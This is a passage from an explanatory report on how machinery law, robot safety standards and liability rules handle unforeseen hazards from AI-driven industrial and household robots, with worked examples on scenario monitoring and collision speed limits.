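Learned constraints also need retesting whenever the model changes. A program with a half-metre stop distance behaves the same way until somebody edits it. But when a company runs its robot on a closed model over the internet, the developer may change or withdraw the version the company tested, and the earlier refusal rates may not apply to the replacement.

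## What evidence law and certification accept in place of a complete list

Governments have to decide which robots companies may sell, even though nobody can test a robot on unknown hazards. Machinery law handles this by requiring manufacturers to look for reasonably foreseeable hazards, reduce the risks and tell users about any that remain, without requiring proof that the list of hazards is complete.

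### "Reasonably foreseeable" as a legal test

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must carry out a risk assessment much like the one in ISO 12100, keep the technical file for at least ten years and declare that the machine meets the safety requirements. Those requirements cover hazards that arise when people use the machine as the manufacturer foresaw, or in "foreseeable abnormal situations". If current technology cannot fully meet a requirement, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

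US law has a similar limit. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

The EU defines foreseeable misuse as ISO does, by reference to readily predictable human behaviour. A recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose) in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) adds that a machine fails the requirements only under conditions that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A manufacturer should therefore plan for a warehouse worker who reaches around a slow gate, but probably not for a thief who switches the robot on at night.

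The test depends heavily on how broadly somebody describes the hazard. In the lamp example, anyone could predict that a robot moving household objects will sometimes pull something else over, though nobody could have predicted that this cord would catch on that pitcher. After an accident, the injured person will prefer the broad description and the manufacturer the narrow one.

Trained models may make it harder for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen a danger. Most of the models in LBJ-Bench recognised the hazards when asked about them. That argument will be weak if the company could have learned of the danger by asking its own robot's model before the sale.

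The test gives less guidance when a robot takes open-ended tasks. The European Union defines most machinery as parts "joined together for a specific application". If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, its control system must also keep it within "its defined task and movement space". A warehouse company can define both precisely, but an assessment of "household help, anywhere in the home" would have no clear stopping point. The manufacturer could approve a short list of tasks and block the rest, but this would make the robot much less useful.

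Some home robots may fall outside the regulation, because it excludes household appliances that come under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is presumably an appliance, but a humanoid that cooks and tidies is a borderline case, like the ones Hart raised about vehicles in the park.

### Robot standards in late 2026

Standards supply the technical detail that laws leave out. They are mostly voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows one that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

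| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | In force |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | The US version of ISO 10218 | In force |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, such as servants and walking aids | First edition from 2014; ISO has been working on a wider revision for service robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance to stay upright | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
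| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in safety functions | In preparation in mid-2026 |

None of the evidence accepted in place of a complete list guarantees that every hazard is covered. According to BSI, the British standards body, an older edition of ISO 10218-1 describes "basic hazards" and ways to eliminate or adequately reduce the risks. It includes a note that particular applications, such as welding, can create additional hazards. That edition also excludes service and consumer robots.

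ISO 13482 is more relevant to a kitchen robot. Its 2014 edition requires that a robot's wrong autonomous decisions not create an unacceptable risk of harm. In principle, this covers a robot that serves peanuts to someone with an allergy, even if no rule mentions peanuts. But it has the same weakness as the other short general rules discussed earlier, because an inspector still needs some way to find out which wrong decisions the robot will make.

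A humanoid robot in a factory has no safety standard of its own. BSI explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance, and that ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is being written to fill this gap. Work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is likely around the middle of 2028.

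The delay matters because EU law requires that machines be stable enough not to fall over and that a power failure not create a hazard. A two-legged robot that suddenly loses power cannot easily meet either requirement. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes around the corner, but this helps only while the robot still has power. Until the standard exists, each manufacturer has to make its own case that such a measure is good enough.

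The finished standard will still leave out a lot. DIN lists hazards that the draft does not cover, including those from freezers, explosive surroundings and dangerous loads such as acids. These probably include the bin of solvent in the warehouse. The draft also covers only industrial environments, which a related ISO draft defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so nobody could use it to approve a humanoid for a home.

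### Learned safety components

The Machinery Regulation is stricter about safety functions that use machine learning. If a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must assess it, whether a company sells it separately or builds it into a machine. This is because, according to another recital, such systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems, all of which could make harm more likely or more severe.

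The regulation also limits what a robot may learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the robot nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Under these rules, a robot could learn a faster route to the conveyor, but it could not adopt a shorter stopping distance because that distance had usually worked.

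It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that a company trains once and then freezes. The recitals exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen person detector cannot learn after the sale, but nobody programmed its decisions step by step. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that the stricter rules do cover frozen models. This fits the purpose of the rules, since freezing a model does not make it less opaque or less dependent on its training data. A manufacturer could still reasonably read the exemption as covering frozen models. A person detector would then fall under a different procedure, which can let the manufacturer do the assessment itself if it follows suitable standards.

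The rules changed again in the summer of 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from most of the direct requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that the Machinery Regulation will still apply from January 2027.

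The regulation therefore applies for about a year and a half without its new AI requirements. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. Where no recognised standard exists, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base the risk assessment on current technical standards and also consider the state of science, to avoid liability.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. EUROGIP points out that the existing safety requirements apply in full during the gap. Both are right. A manufacturer that sells a robot in 2027 must keep its control system from causing hazards, and must correct, withdraw or recall the robot if it does not comply. Where the risks justify it, the manufacturer must also test samples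 of robots already on the market. But the regulation will not yet include the detailed duties to monitor the AI.

### How ISO 21448 treats unknown dangers

Carmakers already have a standard that deals openly with dangers nobody has found. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing has broken, such as one that brakes hard because its camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. It sorts scenarios into four categories, shown here with household examples:

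| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The robot carries an empty cup across a clear floor | The robot lifts a lamp whose cord has caught on a pitcher |
| Unknown | The robot meets a new kind of pan and handles it correctly | The robot puts a new cleaning tablet in a glass of orange juice |

Developers first analyse the system to find conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour. They address these known unsafe scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use, for example by not letting it drive in fog. They then test under varied conditions, in simulation and on real roads, to look for unknown unsafe scenarios, and address any they find in the same way. Before release, they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and they keep watching for new scenarios afterwards.

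Nobody can count the unknown unsafe scenarios, so developers have to estimate their number from how often new dangers appear, as with the incident records described earlier.

How quickly monitoring shrinks this category depends on how many scenarios the danger is spread across. Suppose two fleets each run 1.1 million hours a year and have one dangerous event per 10,000 hours, or 110 events a year. In the warehouse fleet, ten scenarios cause all the events, so each happens about 11 times a year. The company will probably see all ten within the first year and can then fix them.

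In the household fleet, 1,000 equally likely scenarios cause the same number of events. Each then happens 0.11 times a year on average, and the chance of seeing a particular one during the year is

1 − e^(−0.11) ≈ 10%

After a year, the household company has seen about 100 of the 1,000 scenarios. If it fixes only those, its robots will still have about 99 dangerous events the following year. It would do better if each fix covered a whole class of scenarios, as a general rule can. Without such fixes, monitoring improves safety slowly where the original list is weakest.

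Robotics has not adopted ISO 21448 as a requirement. The standard applies only to road vehicles, and the published scopes of the robot standards above do not use its four categories. Some of its reasoning has still reached robotics. Agility Robotics, for example, wants monitoring after release that would look for "new conditions not anticipated during development" and for models whose performance drifts over time. This reasoning may be harder to apply to household robots than to cars, because a household robot's scenarios also vary with what the user asks it to do, while a car's task is always driving.

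### Fixed behaviour or measured performance

Certifiers generally want to test behaviour that will stay the same, and the Machinery Regulation largely supports this approach. Developers of general-purpose robots would like approval to depend more on how well the robot performs in tests and in use.

The certifiers' best argument is that a certificate describes the robot that was tested. If the company replaces the model a week later, the test results describe a robot that is no longer in use. Measured performance is also weak evidence of a very low accident rate, because demonstrating one takes millions of harm-free hours and a major update could mean starting the count again. Good averages can hide a serious weakness, such as GPT-6 Astra's record in the poisoning scenes. Monitoring often discovers a hazard only after it has endangered somebody, possibly a child who never agreed to take part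 in a test.

Developers can answer that fixed behaviour may be consistently wrong, as in the reflector accident. Testing a robot on fixed tasks also reveals little about how it will handle tasks that users invent. Most importantly, a company that is not allowed to change its robot cannot correct it quickly. If a near miss in one home shows in March that the robot leaves medicine within reach of children, families are better off if every robot is updated in April than if they wait until autumn for a newly certified version.

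China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027, show what performance-based approval might look like. According to the Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a robot must pick up rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85%. A shared simulator lets different companies run the same tests. E Lei, who works on standards at the Beijing humanoid robot centre that led the drafting of one of the six, calls the figures minimum requirements.

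These thresholds make robots easier to compare, but they measure skill more than safety. A robot that tries to pick up rigid objects 50 times a day could fail five of those times and still meet the standard. Dropping a spoon would count the same as dropping a pan of hot oil.

The Chinese standards also recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. This is slow for walking, but a humanoid is heavy. With Digit 5's weight of 129 kilograms and the collision formula for a brief knock to the chest, the limit would be

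v = 280 / √(30.5 × 25,000) ≈ 0.32 m/s

The calculation treats the whole robot as one rigid mass, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests that a robot could stay within the recommended speed and still hit someone too hard if it failed to brake.

Some critics of current standards also want a fixed layer of protection. In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) argues that the standards assume predictable movements inside fixed cells, and proposes a "virtual cell" whose boundaries change as people and robots move. He would replace some expensive safety-rated parts with several cheaper sensors of different kinds, but he also wants a predictable safety system underneath the AI in case the AI's perception fails. His company, 3Laws, sells robot safety software, so he has a commercial interest in this arrangement. The arrangement is still sensible, provided the company tests whether the cheaper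 sensors fail together.

The two sides could probably agree to handle collisions with a fixed layer that an inspector can test and a learned system above it that the company measures and updates. They have less room to agree on peanuts or medicine, where a regulator has to accept measured performance, require a person's confirmation, or bar the robot from the task. The company can defend measured performance more easily if it starts with tasks where a mistake does little harm, counts near misses as well as injuries, and decides in advance what failure rate would make it withdraw a task.

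### Who pays when nobody foresaw the hazard

A robot can meet every safety requirement and still injure somebody. Liability law then determines who pays for the injury.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Singh (2026), in *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?*, explains that the directive treats AI systems as products and does not require the injured person to prove negligence. The manufacturer can be liable even if the defect came from something the robot learned after the sale or from a failure to update the software. The injured person still has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although the directive makes this easier.

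Failing to think of a hazard is therefore a poor defence. The directive allows a manufacturer to argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. A manufacturer would struggle to argue this about the lamp cord or the medicine bottle, because people have long known about both dangers. The argument might succeed for the cleaning tablet if nobody knew that it reacts with orange juice. The family would then have to claim against the tablet's maker, who might have the same defence, or pay for the harm themselves.

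The operator, meaning whoever puts the robot to work, may also be liable. Singh reports that an analysis for the European Parliament recommends strict liability for operators, with compulsory insurance. This is fairly straightforward for a warehouse company, and injured workers can often claim workers' compensation without proving fault, as in Ohio. At home, the operator may be an injured child's parent, and there is usually no scheme comparable to workers' compensation. Compensation is therefore less certain in homes, where unforeseen hazards are most likely.

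Finding out what went wrong can also be difficult. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, and they fear that the driver will be blamed. The Machinery Regulation will require self-evolving machines to record data on safety-related decisions, but only so that manufacturers can prove compliance when an authority asks. The liability directive lets a court order a company to disclose evidence, if the evidence still exists. The company has to keep the recordings for one year, but an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim.
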